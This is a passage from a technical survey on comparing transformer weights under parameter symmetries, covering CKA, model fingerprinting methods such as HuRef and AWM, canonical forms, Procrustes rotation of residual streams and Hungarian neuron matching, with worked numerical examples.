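This number, ρ, measures how much the head's scores can depend on position. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, ρ had a rank correlation of −0.55 to −0.74 with how strongly a head acts as an induction head. In each model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ. An invariant computed from weights alone can therefore carry information about what a head does.

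Bento also points out that ρ can change when all the scores of one position shift by the same amount, even though this shift doesn't affect the softmax output. He expects weight decay to keep this effect small. More generally, an invariant is only known to be unaffected by the symmetries it has been checked against, and it may still change under others.

### Activation similarity

Activation similarity measures compare how each model arranges a set of inputs. Let X contain one model's activations, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. The representational similarity matrix is then XXᵀ, and a rotation leaves it unchanged because (XQᵀ)(XQᵀ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well two such matrices agree. In its linear form, with K = XXᵀ for one model and L = YYᵀ for the other,

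CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH)·tr(LHLH)),

where H = I − 11ᵀ/m subtracts the mean over the m inputs. The result lies between 0 and 1. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, prove that neither a rotation nor a common scale factor changes it. Reordering neurons is a special case of a rotation, so CKA ignores that too.

Rescaling neurons by separate factors does change CKA. On the three inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hidden layers of networks A and B have a CKA of only 0.55, although the networks compute the same function. The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Changing A's first outgoing weight from 3 to −3 changes the function but not the hidden activations, so the CKA between the old and new hidden layers is exactly 1. (Theiss and colleagues' constructed networks show the same two errors for similarity matrices in general.)

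A high CKA score is weak evidence that two trained language models are closely related. Zeng and colleagues tested REEF, which compares activations using CKA, on 45 pairs of independently trained models with about 7 billion parameters. The scores averaged 42 out of 100, and LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, which share no weights, scored 94. Min and Wang give one reason in *DOCS*. Residual connections carry earlier activations forward, so layers can have correlated activations even if their weights differ greatly. They also note that applying linear CKA directly to weights gives any two orthogonal matrices a score of 1, because WWᵀ = I for every orthogonal matrix W.

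Keeping the separate measurements in a comparison is often more informative than combining them into one score. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers*, propose recording vector lengths, cosines between pairs of vectors, and principal angles between subspaces, none of which change under rotation. They don't report results. Subtracting one model's table of cosines from the other's shows which inputs' vectors have moved relative to the others, but not which direction in the residual stream accounts for the change.

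The table shows which symmetries change each measure once the gains are folded. "Same" also covers symmetries that don't act on the quantity at all.

| Measure | Neuron order | Neuron scale | Coordinates inside a head | Stream rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, entry by entry | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Neuron activations, by position | changes | changes | same | same |
| QK product (Cₖ and Dₖ with RoPE) | same | same | same | changes |
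| OV product | same | same | same | changes |
| W₂W₁ (W_down·W_up in SwiGLU) | same | same | same | changes |
| Singular values of these products | same | same | same | same |
| These products between token embeddings | same | same | same | same |
| Linear CKA of neuron activations | same | changes | same | same |
| Linear CKA of stream activations | same | same | same | same |

A single score doesn't show where a model changed. If a model has 1,024 heads and the similarity of one falls from 1 to 0, the average over all heads falls by less than 0.001. Separate values for each layer and head narrow the search. But the heads of unrelated models have no common order, so the analyst still has to decide which heads to compare.

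### Fingerprinting language models

Owners of open models use weight invariants to check whether someone has built on their model without acknowledging it. *HuRef* (2023), by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, first compares two models by the cosine similarity of their complete weight vectors, scaled so that identical directions score 100. Ten descendants of LLaMA-7B scored at least 99.5 against the original, while four independently trained models scored at most 1.5. But anyone can reorder a copied model's neurons, which lowers this similarity without affecting the output.

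The method therefore replaces the raw weights with three matrices per layer. Let the columns of E be the embeddings of a fixed set of tokens. In the notation used here, the matrices are

EᵀW_QᵀW_KE, EᵀW_OW_VE and EᵀW₂W₁E.

*HuRef* uses rare tokens because later training is likely to change their embeddings least. It takes the matrices from the last two layers and scores two models by the cosine similarity between their matrices.

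*HuRef* considers three ways to disguise a copied model: inserting invertible matrices inside the heads, reordering the feed-forward neurons, and reordering the coordinates of the residual stream. Even if someone applies all three at once, the matrices they add cancel algebraically in the products above. The disguised copy therefore gets the same score as the original, apart from rounding, while the cosine similarity of the raw weights can fall to about zero. A full rotation of the residual stream, which *HuRef* does not list, also cancels.

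Without the embeddings, the third product is W₂W₁, which equals 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 2) = (3, 2) for network A and 2·(0, 1) + 1·(3, 0) = (3, 2) for network B. Reversing the signs of the incoming and outgoing weights of A's first neuron also gives (3, 2), but the resulting network outputs 0 instead of 3 at (1, 0). Equal products are necessary but not sufficient for equivalence under reordering and rescaling.

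The derivation also leaves out the normalisation layers, so someone could divide one normalisation gain by 1,000 and multiply the matching column of every matrix that reads from it by 1,000. The function would stay the same, but that coordinate would dominate the first of the three matrices, and the score could drop sharply. Folding the gains into the weights of both models before computing the three matrices prevents this. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, a paper at ICML 2025, confirms that HuRef withstands simple output-preserving changes but describes others that evade it.

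The scores separated descendants from unrelated models well when the models were undisguised. Thirteen descendants of LLaMA-7B scored between 82.6 and 99.97 against it. Most pairs among 28 independently trained models scored close to zero, although OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, two sizes from one series, scored 46. When *HuRef* compared 51 descendants with 18 possible base models, the right base scored highest for every descendant.

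Another of its experiments compared four models with 350 million parameters, trained on the same batches with the same settings but different random seeds. They scored only 2.1 to 2.4 against one another, whereas models that differed only by the three symmetries would have scored 100. Independent training therefore produces weight differences that these symmetries can't account for, even when the data are identical.

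Zeng and colleagues developed AWM as a successor, because HuRef's scores drop after long further training. AWM works in four steps:

1. Take the embeddings of the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies.
2. Find the one-to-one matching of embedding coordinates that makes them most similar, ignoring signs, and then read off the signs.
3. Apply this reordering and these signs to one model's query and key matrices.
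4. Compare the matrices with a version of CKA that corrects for bias in small samples, and average the results over the layers.

Rotations inside the heads, including those that RoPE permits, do not affect the CKA step. Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 60 pairs consisting of a base model and its descendant, and on 90 pairs of unrelated models.

| Result | HuRef | REEF | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
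| Mean score of unrelated 7B pairs (out of 100) | 3.56 | 42.47 | 0.49 |
| Mean score of unrelated 13B pairs (out of 100) | 2.17 | 47.44 | 0.26 |
| Chance that a related pair scores above an unrelated one | 0.957 | 0.778 | 1.000 |
| Descendants detected at a 1% false-positive rate | 87% | 30% | 100% |
| The same, after extensive further pretraining | 50% | 20% | 100% |

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports much better results for the older methods, with HuRef and REEF both identifying the right base for all 48 descendants in its test. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. To pick the best match among several candidates, a method only has to score the true base highest. Judging a single pair requires a threshold that works for all models, which is hard to find for REEF because it gives unrelated models high scores.

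AWM's perfect result doesn't extend to every way of disguising a copied model. The method accounts only for the reorderings, sign flips and common scale factor that pass through an RMSNorm with separate gains. Someone who folds the gains into the weights can apply any rotation to the residual stream and release the result as an ordinary model with all its gains set to 1. Each embedding coordinate of that copy is a mixture of all the original ones, so step 2 finds no good match, and AWM would probably classify the copy as unrelated. The same rotation would leave HuRef's matrices unchanged if both models had folded gains. HuRef is therefore safer against this disguise, although AWM is better at detecting heavily trained descendants.

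Other recent methods use spectra, which a rotation can't change. Zhang and Zheng's SELF (2025) computes a fingerprint from the singular values and eigenvalues of the attention weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) and *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also use spectral fingerprints.

A good fingerprint has to ignore the changes that fine-tuning makes, so it is a poor tool for finding them. Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 99.93 against its base under AWM, even though fine-tuning turned a text predictor into an assistant. The score establishes ancestry, which helps decide whether the models need aligning, but it doesn't show what the training changed.

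### Balancing and sorting networks A and B

A canonical form keeps all the weights, so it can show where two models differ. For a network with one ReLU layer, two steps remove the usual freedom to rescale and reorder neurons. The first step rescales each neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. If the incoming weights (including the bias) have length w and the outgoing weights have length a, multiplying the incoming weights by c = √(a/w) and dividing the outgoing weights by c makes both lengths √(wa). The second step sorts the neurons by this length, longest first.

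| Neuron | Incoming | Outgoing | Factor c | Balanced incoming | Balanced outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0) | 3 | √3 | (√3, 0) | √3 |
| A, second | (0, 2) | 1 | 1/√2 | (0, √2) | √2 |
| B, first | (0, 1) | 2 | √2 | (0, √2) | √2 |
| B, second | (3, 0) | 1 | 1/√3 | (√3, 0) | √3 |

Sorting leaves A's neurons in place and swaps B's. Both networks become (√3, 0, 0, √2, √3, √2), so the distance between them falls from 4 to 0. Balancing has also reduced the sum of each network's squared weights to its minimum, 10.

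Real differences between models remain after these steps. In canonical form, the variant of B with an outgoing weight of 2.1 differs from A only in the neuron that takes x₂ as input, where two weights are √2.1 instead of √2. Subtracting the weights now shows which neuron changed, and the distance between the two models falls from 3.98 to 0.05.

### Canonical forms for a transformer

The first step for a transformer is folding. TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models, can do this when it loads a model. For models with LayerNorm, it can also centre the matrices that write to the residual stream and the folded matrices that read from it, and move the value biases into the attention layer's output bias.

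Another option in TransformerLens subtracts the average row of the unembedding matrix from every row. This shifts all the token scores at a position by the same amount, which Zhao and colleagues list as the translation symmetry of softmax. It isn't a parameter symmetry under a strict definition that counts the token scores as the output, but it is harmless when only the probabilities matter.

These steps don't choose coordinates inside the heads. Without RoPE, the singular value decomposition of the QK product can do that. It writes the product as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ contains the singular values in descending order. Setting

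W_Q = Σ^(1/2)Uᵀ and W_K = Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ

gives the same product and equally large queries and keys. Morrow suggests that rebalancing queries and keys could put weights into a canonical form during training. Balance alone isn't enough, though, because rotating the queries and keys together preserves it. The decomposition also settles that rotation, provided the singular values are distinct, and leaves only a sign for each coordinate. The OV product works the same way, with W_O = UΣ^(1/2) and W_V = Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ. In grouped-query attention, the heads of a group share one value matrix, so their output matrices have to be stacked on top of one another before the decomposition.

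The decomposition of the QK product can't be used with RoPE, because it would mix coordinate pairs that have to stay separate. Instead, within each pair, the analyst can scale the two query rows and the two key rows to the same total size, then rotate both sets by the same angle until the query rows are perpendicular, with the longer one first.

Principal axes can fix the coordinates of the residual stream. Running the model on a standard text and averaging xxᵀ over the stream vectors x at one chosen layer gives a matrix M. Its eigenvectors are the principal axes, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared activation along its axis. Rotating the stream by an orthogonal matrix Q changes M to QMQᵀ and rotates the eigenvectors by Q. Coordinates along these eigenvectors, sorted by eigenvalue, are therefore the same for both versions, apart from signs. The whole model has to use the axes from the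 chosen layer, because the symmetry permits only one rotation across all layers. Computing M from the token embeddings instead avoids the need for a text.

François and Ravera describe the general idea behind this step, which is to compute a frame from the activations and express the activations in it. They develop the mathematics but don't test it on trained models. Chang and Chang propose dividing each principal coordinate by its standard deviation (whitening) and then doing a Procrustes fit between models. Unlike a rotation, whitening removes real differences in how strongly the models use each direction.

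The last step is to sort the feed-forward neurons. The other symmetries should leave the sort key unchanged, so the neurons can be sorted by the length of their weights but not by their first weight, which changes under a stream rotation. In SwiGLU layers, the up and down weights can be balanced first, and requiring the inner product of each neuron's gate and up weights to be positive fixes the sign.

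### How near-ties break a canonical form

A canonical form that sorts neurons by weight size can create a large distance between two networks that compute nearly the same function. Suppose a network computes 3·ReLU(x₁) + 2.99·ReLU(x₂), and fine-tuning changes 2.99 to 3.01. In balanced form, the second neuron's weights grow from √2.99 to √3.01, and the distance between the two networks is 0.008 if the neurons keep their places. But the second neuron now has larger weights than the first, so sorting each network separately swaps the neurons in the fine-tuned network only, and the distance becomes 3.46.

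In a wide layer, neurons usually have nearly equal sort keys. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward layer. If their sort keys were spread evenly between 1 and 2, changing one key by 0.01 would move that neuron past about 143 others. A neuron that moves from the end of the list to the front shifts every other neuron by one place.

A better sort key would not solve this problem, because any rule for ordering the neurons must make the canonical form change discontinuously somewhere. Suppose two neurons each have at least two weights, and each moves continuously to the other's starting position without the two ever coinciding. The final network differs from the original only in the order of its neurons, so it must have the same canonical form. But a form that changed continuously would have followed each neuron along its path and ended with the two swapped.

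Principal axes have the same weakness when two eigenvalues are close. The matrix [[1.001, 0], [0, 0.999]] has the coordinate axes as its eigenvectors. Changing the two zeros to 0.001 turns the eigenvectors by 22.5°, and changing them to 0.01 turns them by 42°. The angle depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between the eigenvalues. The same happens to the singular vectors of a head product when two singular values nearly coincide.

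| Step | Effect of a small change in the weights |
|---|---|
| Folding, centring and moving biases | Small |
| Balancing lengths | Small, except in nearly silent neurons |
| Sorting neurons | Neurons change places when their keys cross |
| Decomposing head products | Coordinates rotate when singular values are close |
| Principal axes of the stream | Axes rotate when eigenvalues are close |

Nearly silent neurons are an exception because balancing takes a square root. If the incoming weights have length 1, increasing the outgoing length from 0 to 0.0001 raises both balanced lengths from 0 to 0.01.

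An analyst can limit the damage from close eigenvalues by grouping directions with similar eigenvalues into blocks and comparing the blocks by their principal angles, instead of comparing individual axes. This works in the example because the two eigenvectors turn a long way but stay in the same plane. The comparison loses some detail about where in the block a change lies.

### Process both models in the same way

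Processing only one of two models creates weight differences that don't affect the function, even when the models are identical. For example, the distance between network A and its own balanced form is 1.63. If every normalisation gain in a transformer is 0.5, folding halves all the weights that read from the stream, so every matrix containing those weights differs between a folded copy and an unfolded one. This can easily happen when only one of the models is loaded through TransformerLens, or when the two are loaded with different options. Folding at 16-bit precision also adds rounding errors, which are much smaller in 32-bit arithmetic.

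Even identical processing can create differences between a model and its fine-tune, because near-ties may resolve differently in the two models. It is safer to fold and centre both, then compute the neuron order and any rotations from the base model alone and apply them to both. These reorderings and rotations don't change either model's function, whatever its weights, and neurons that started in the same position stay together. In the example with 2.99 and 3.01, using the first network's order for both gives a distance of 0.008 instead of 3.46.

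## Rotate one residual stream onto the other

A canonical form chooses each model's axes separately, so a near-tie can give two similar models very different axes. Fitting one model's axes directly to the other's avoids this. For the residual stream, this means finding the orthogonal matrix Q that brings model A's stream vectors as close as possible to model B's. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. After folding the normalisation layers into the weights, an analyst can write Q into A's weights without changing the function A computes.

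### The Procrustes solution

Take m pairs of vectors, where xᵢ comes from model A and yᵢ from model B. The fit minimises the total squared distance

E(Q) = Σᵢ ‖Qxᵢ − yᵢ‖² = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² + Σᵢ ‖yᵢ‖² − 2 Σᵢ yᵢᵀQxᵢ.

The sums of squared lengths don't depend on Q, because an orthogonal matrix preserves length. The best Q is therefore the one that maximises Σᵢ yᵢᵀQxᵢ. Collect the pairs in the cross-product matrix C = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ and take its singular value decomposition C = UΛVᵀ, where Λ has the singular values s₁, s₂, … on its diagonal. Then

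Σᵢ yᵢᵀQxᵢ = tr(CᵀQ) = tr(VΛUᵀQ) = tr(ΛZ), with Z = UᵀQV.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal and none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace Σₖ sₖZₖₖ is therefore at most the sum of the singular values, and it reaches this maximum when Z = I. Solving UᵀQV = I gives

Q = UVᵀ.

If B is an exact rotated copy of A, so that yᵢ = Rxᵢ, and the vectors xᵢ span the whole stream, the fit returns Q = R. The solution may include a reflection, which is harmless because the symmetry includes reflections too.

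For a two-dimensional example, take the pairs x₁ = (2, 0), y₁ = (0.8, 1.9) and x₂ = (0, 2), y₂ = (−1.3, 1.6). The cross-product matrix is

C = [[1.6, −2.6], [3.8, 3.2]],

with singular values 5 and 3 and the orthogonal factors

U = [[−0.141, 0.990], [0.990, 0.141]] and V = [[0.707, 0.707], [0.707, −0.707]].

Their product UVᵀ is Q = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]], a rotation by 53°. It takes x₁ to (1.2, 1.6) and x₂ to (−1.6, 1.2), which reduces the total squared error from 6.9 to 8 + 8.5 − 2·(5 + 3) = 0.5. No rotation can remove the remaining error, because x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular while y₁ and y₂ are 62° apart.

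Multiplying the whole stream by a positive constant is also a symmetry, so the analyst can fit a common scale. The best scale is the sum of the singular values divided by Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖², which is 8/8 = 1 in the example.

### Where the pairs come from

The simplest pairs are the two models' embeddings of the same token. Two models that use the Llama 3 vocabulary have more than 128,000 such pairs, and the fit doesn't require running either model. But embeddings describe only the start of the stream. Also, in independently trained models, tokens that almost never appear in the training data keep embeddings close to their random starting values, which adds noise to the fit.

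In every layer, the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream contain vectors of the stream's width. Theus and colleagues collect these vectors from both models and use them to fit a single Q. The fit requires knowing which vectors in the two models correspond, but the order of the neurons and the coordinates inside the attention heads are arbitrary, and their rule for matching neurons itself requires Q. An analyst can first fit Q to the embeddings, whose pairing is known, and then alternate between matching neurons and refitting Q.

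Activations show which directions the models use. The analyst runs both models on the same text and pairs the stream vectors at the same layer and token position, which is easiest if the models share a tokenizer. Squared error gives the largest vectors the most influence, and the tokens at the start of a text often have extremely large ones. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) leaves out the first two positions of each text when looking for stable matches. An analyst who subtracts each model's mean activation before fitting should add it back before measuring the error, because a constant shift between two streams is not a parameter symmetry.

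### How many pairs the fit needs

An orthogonal matrix of width d has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, which is 8,386,560 at width 4,096. With too few pairs, the fit succeeds even on unrelated data. Random vectors in a wide space are almost perpendicular to each other and almost equally long, and a rotation can map any set of perpendicular vectors of equal length onto any other such set.

The table shows how strong this effect is at width 4,096 if all the vectors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so there is no relationship to find. Each value is the average cosine between Qxᵢ and yᵢ, derived from random matrix theory.

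| Pairs used for the fit | Average cosine on those pairs | Average cosine on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 409,600 | 0.08 | 0 |

With 4,096 pairs, the squared error on the fitted data is half the squared length of the yᵢ, so the rotation seems to explain half of the activations. On new pairs, the squared error is twice the squared length of the yᵢ, which is worse than predicting zero.

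The error therefore has to be measured on text that was not used to fit the rotation. Splitting the data by document is best, because neighbouring tokens in a document have similar activations. For the same reason, 10,000 tokens from a few documents contain less information than 10,000 independent pairs. Shuffling the pairs and refitting shows how well a rotation can fit by chance on real activations, which are less evenly spread than normally distributed vectors.

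### Trained streams have preferred axes

Apart from the normalisation layers, the architecture treats all axes of the residual stream alike, but training makes some axes behave differently from others. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues counted the stream coordinates that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value on a test batch, and found 20 to 60 out of 1,280 in a typical layer. If features pointed in random directions, each large value would be spread over many coordinates.

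They measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for normally distributed values and nearly 1,280 for a vector with one nonzero coordinate out of 1,280. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above the value near 3 expected for features in random directions. After a random rotation of the same activations, it was almost exactly 3.

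LayerNorm was an obvious suspect, because its operations depend on the axes. However, replacing it with a single-gain RMSNorm left the distribution as heavy-tailed as before, if not more so. To test for effects of rounding, Elhage and colleagues trained two further models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers:

- In one model, every layer used the same rotation. The kurtosis in the stream was about 3, but the activations still had heavy tails in the axes that the layers used for their computations.
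- In the other, every read and write had its own rotation. Only small tails remained.

Both models performed as well as the ordinary one. The preferred axes therefore appear to be a side effect of training when all layers share the same axes. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam causes them, because it scales each weight's update separately, but they didn't test this.

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum. They compared the two at equal loss, which gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. This is strong evidence that Adam matters, though only for one small model.

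Adam is probably not the only factor. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) kept AdamW but replaced the normalisation layers with other ways of stabilising training, and the outliers shrank greatly. They shrank further with SOAP, an optimiser that scales updates along learned axes instead of the coordinate axes. Rounding a standard 125-million-parameter model to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 16.00 to 63.4, but rounding a model with both changes raised it only from 14.71 to 14.87. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Adam with Muon, which processes the update of a whole weight matrix at once. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks and slightly higher kurtosis on another. *S2D* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of optimisation.

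Individual stream coordinates can therefore have some meaning in a comparison, even though the function doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Independent training may put the outliers at different positions and give them different signs, so it makes sense to try matching single coordinates before using a rotation that mixes all of them.

### Full rotation or signed permutation

Unless the gains are folded, an RMSNorm model allows only signed permutations of the stream, except that coordinates can also be mixed with each other if their gains are equal in every layer's normalisation. Sweeney checked five released models and found up to 345 coordinates with tied gains within a layer, but no pair whose gains were equal in all layers.

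The best signed permutation uses the one-to-one pairing of rows and columns that maximises the sum of the absolute entries |Cᵢⱼ|, and each sign matches that of the chosen entry. The Hungarian algorithm solves this assignment problem exactly. In the two-dimensional example, the absolute off-diagonal entries add up to 2.6 + 3.8 = 6.4 and the diagonal ones to 1.6 + 3.2 = 4.8, so the best signed permutation is the quarter turn P = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]. Its error is 3.7, compared with 0.5 for the full rotation and 6.9 for no change.

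The matching must use the absolute value of the correlation because a coordinate's true partner can have the opposite sign. Their correlation is then strongly negative, so maximising signed correlation misses the right match. Sweeney tested this by applying known signed permutations to RMSNorm models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Matching by signed correlation recovered only 49.4 to 49.9% of the pairing, while matching by absolute value recovered all of it.

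Signs also matter for anything an analyst wants to move between models. Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of additional weights) to classify the sentiment of film reviews with Qwen2.5-1.5B, then moved it into a relabelled copy of the model. The adapter's accuracy was 94.5% in the original and 94.4% in the copy when Sweeney applied both the order and the signs. With the right order but no signs, accuracy was 52.3%, about the same as without the adapter.

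Fitted signs still need checking. When Sweeney shuffled the tokens so that they were no longer correctly paired, 49.7% of the fitted signs were negative, so chance alone produces a fit in which about half the coordinates seem to have flipped.

The full rotation is better for comparing directions in two folded models because it covers the whole symmetry. But it mixes every coordinate into all the others, so a signed permutation is better when the result has to be stated in terms of individual coordinates. Sweeney also gives a measure of how close a fitted Q is to its nearest signed permutation P, tr(QᵀP)/d, which is 1 if Q is itself a signed permutation and 0.8 in the example.

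### Do independently trained models differ only by a rotation?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) claims that independently trained transformers compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a nearly random rotation. McCann, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, studied nine Pythia-70m models trained from different random seeds, each with a stream width of 512. The paper also covers two-layer models with 104,448 parameters that track nested brackets.

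McCann trained an SAE on one model's activations, applied it to another model's, and measured the explained variance of the reconstruction. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. Across the sites tested in the Pythia models, the average ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 without alignment and from 0.85 to 0.99 after a Procrustes fit. For bracket models trained from independent starting weights, it ranged from −1.53 to −0.58 before the fit and from 0.965 to 0.987 after it.

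The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity was 31.99, close to the expected distance of about √(2·512) = 32 for a random orthogonal matrix of this width. Their eigenvalues were also distributed like those of random rotations, and the nearest permutation was no closer than it would be to a random rotation.

These results are weaker evidence for the claim than they appear. The explained variance compares the SAE's output with its input, the rotated activations, so it doesn't measure how close those activations are to the other model's. In one set of bracket models, random normal noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, nearly as high as the rotated activations. A high score may therefore reflect little more than the rotation matching the covariances.

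Comparing when individual latents are active is a stricter test. In the Pythia models, the rotation raised the average correlation between a latent's activity on the two models from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. At most sites, though, fewer than half of the latents reached a correlation of 0.5.

A random-looking Q also isn't evidence that the networks share a function, since fitting two unrelated sets of activations would produce one too. McCann doesn't describe testing the rotations on separate data. Overfitting probably accounts for only a small part of the Pythia result, because 65,536 tokens at width 512 give 128 pairs per dimension, but testing on new text would have shown how much.

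McCann also claims that the rotation transfers steering vectors between models. A steering vector is a direction added to the stream to change a model's behaviour. The experiments applied three unrotated vectors to other Pythia models, where their effect on the output was 1.8 to 10 times as large as in the original model. This shows that unrotated vectors transfer badly, but the experiments did not test whether rotating them fixes the problem.

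Only the bracket models provide evidence that the models compute the same function. Their outputs nearly agree, as expected for a task with one correct answer at every position. McCann didn't compare the Pythia models' outputs. For bracket models that shared their input and output weights, a search over reorderings, rescalings and rotations still left a mean squared difference of 0.26 to 0.30 in the worst-matching weight matrix, well above the threshold of 0.001 set in advance. The effects of removing individual components had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 between models. The results support similar representations but don't show that the models lie on the same orbit, though the search may have missed a better alignment.

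### A stricter test on separate training runs

Sweeney's paper compares Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, two models from separate pretraining runs. It uses 70,656 activation vectors to fit several maps from one model's activations to the other's. It then measures how well each map predicts activations on new data, using R², the share of variance that the map explains.

| Map | R² on new data |
|---|---|
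| No change | −0.971 |
| Permutation | −0.742 |
| Signed permutation | −0.722 |
| Full rotation | 0.146 |
| Unrestricted linear map, with a penalty on large weights | 0.467 |

The rotation explains about 15% of the variance and a general linear map explains three times as much, so these two models differ by much more than a rotation. This doesn't directly contradict McCann's measurements, because the Pythia models share a training set and the two papers measure different things.

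A few individual coordinates do seem to correspond between models. For the smaller pair, Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Sweeney kept only coordinates whose partner and sign were the same on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and code. This left 28 of 896 coordinates, 10 of them with a negative sign. Sweeney then shifted each of these 10 by eight standard deviations in one model and its partner in the other. The resulting changes in the two models' output scores had an average correlation of 0.185 with the fitted sign and −0.010 without it. The largest entry in the full rotation for each of the 10 coordinates gave the same partner and sign. The correlations are low, but they suggest that separate training runs share a few preferred axes.

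For models with a common ancestor, fitting an alignment can give worse results than using none. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, 96.2% of the coordinates matched the same coordinate in the other model. When Sweeney applied an SAE from the base model to the mathematics version, the reconstruction error, as a share of the variance, was 0.673 with no alignment. It rose to 0.817 with a fitted permutation, 0.942 with a signed permutation and 1.115 with a full rotation. Rotation increased one steering vector's effect from 1.176 to 1.342, but reduced the effect of the one tested in the opposite direction from 0.938 to 0.794. These results support using no alignment by default for related models.

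Refitting along a series of snapshots is risky too. Sweeney applied a known relabelling at the start of several fine-tuning runs and then matched each snapshot to the next. In the worst Llama-3.2-1B run, two bad matches out of 750 scrambled nearly all the coordinates, so only 0.29% were recovered over the whole run. Keeping the original relabelling recovered 100%, because fine-tuning hadn't moved the coordinates.

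### Use one rotation for all layers

McCann fits a separate rotation for every pair of models at every site, and Chang and Chang also propose a separate fit for each layer. These fits can be useful for comparing activations, but because of the skip connections, no change to a standard transformer's weights can reproduce them. They can also hide real differences between models more easily, because they have far more free parameters. In a model with 32 layers and a stream width of 4,096, they have about 268 million, compared with 8.4 million for a single shared rotation.

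Layers can have different fitted matrices without needing different rotations. Between two snapshots of one bracket model, the distance of McCann's fitted rotation from the identity was 10.4 at the input and about 3 in the late layers. But the input vectors combine nine meaningful tokens with a six-dimensional position code, so they span at most 15 of the stream's 64 dimensions, and any rotation in the remaining directions fits equally well.

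The analyst can fit one rotation to several layers by computing the cross-product matrix C for each layer, dividing it by the total squared length of that layer's vectors, and adding up the results. The division keeps late layers, where the stream vectors are often much longer, from dominating the fit. The singular value decomposition of the sum then gives a single Q. The analyst can compare Q's error at each layer, on new text, with the error of a rotation fitted to that layer alone. If the separate rotation is clearly better at some layer, the models differ there in a way that a single rotation of the residual stream can't explain, and the diff should keep that difference.

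## Match neurons and attention heads between the models

Rotating one transformer's residual stream onto another's gives the two models common axes but doesn't match their neurons or attention heads. For each layer, the analyst still has to find the order of model B's neurons and heads that brings them closest to model A's. Reordering never changes what B computes, but a wrong match leaves differences in the weight diff that have no effect on the function.

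### The assignment problem

Suppose a layer has three neurons in each model, and all their incoming and outgoing weights are 1, so they differ only in their biases. Model A's neurons are a₁ = ReLU(x + 3), a₂ = ReLU(x) and a₃ = ReLU(x + 8). Model B's are b₁ = ReLU(x + 2), b₂ = ReLU(x + 5) and b₃ = ReLU(x + 8). Let the cost of pairing two neurons be the squared distance between their weights:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
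|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| a₂ | 4 | 25 | 64 |
| a₃ | 36 | 9 | 0 |

Giving each of A's neurons the closest partner still available can fail to minimize the total mismatch. Going through the neurons in order pairs a₁ with b₁ (mismatch 1), a₂ with b₂ (25) and a₃ with b₃ (0), for a total of 26. Repeatedly taking the remaining pair with the smallest mismatch in the whole table gives the same result. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ instead lowers the total to 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, because the mismatch rises by 3 for a₁ but falls by 21 for a₂.

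Finding the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost is the linear assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly, and here it takes three steps:

1. Subtract each row's smallest entry (1, 4 and 0). The rows become (0, 3, 24), (0, 21, 60) and (36, 9, 0).
2. Subtract each column's smallest entry (0, 3 and 0). The rows become (0, 0, 24), (0, 18, 60) and (36, 6, 0).
3. Choose zeros so that every row and every column has exactly one. The only choice is a₁ with b₂, a₂ with b₁ and a₃ with b₃.

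Every pairing uses one entry from each row and each column, so the subtractions lower every total by the same amount, 1 + 4 + 0 + 3 = 8. No remaining entry is negative, so every pairing's original total is at least 8. In larger tables the zeros often don't give a complete pairing at first, so the algorithm makes further subtractions and additions.

The running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For a feed-forward layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 14,336 neurons, the table has about 206 million entries, which is large but manageable. As with rotations, minimising the total squared distance is the same as maximising the total inner product. The methods below use inner products, which measure similarity instead of distance.

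### Match neurons by their activations

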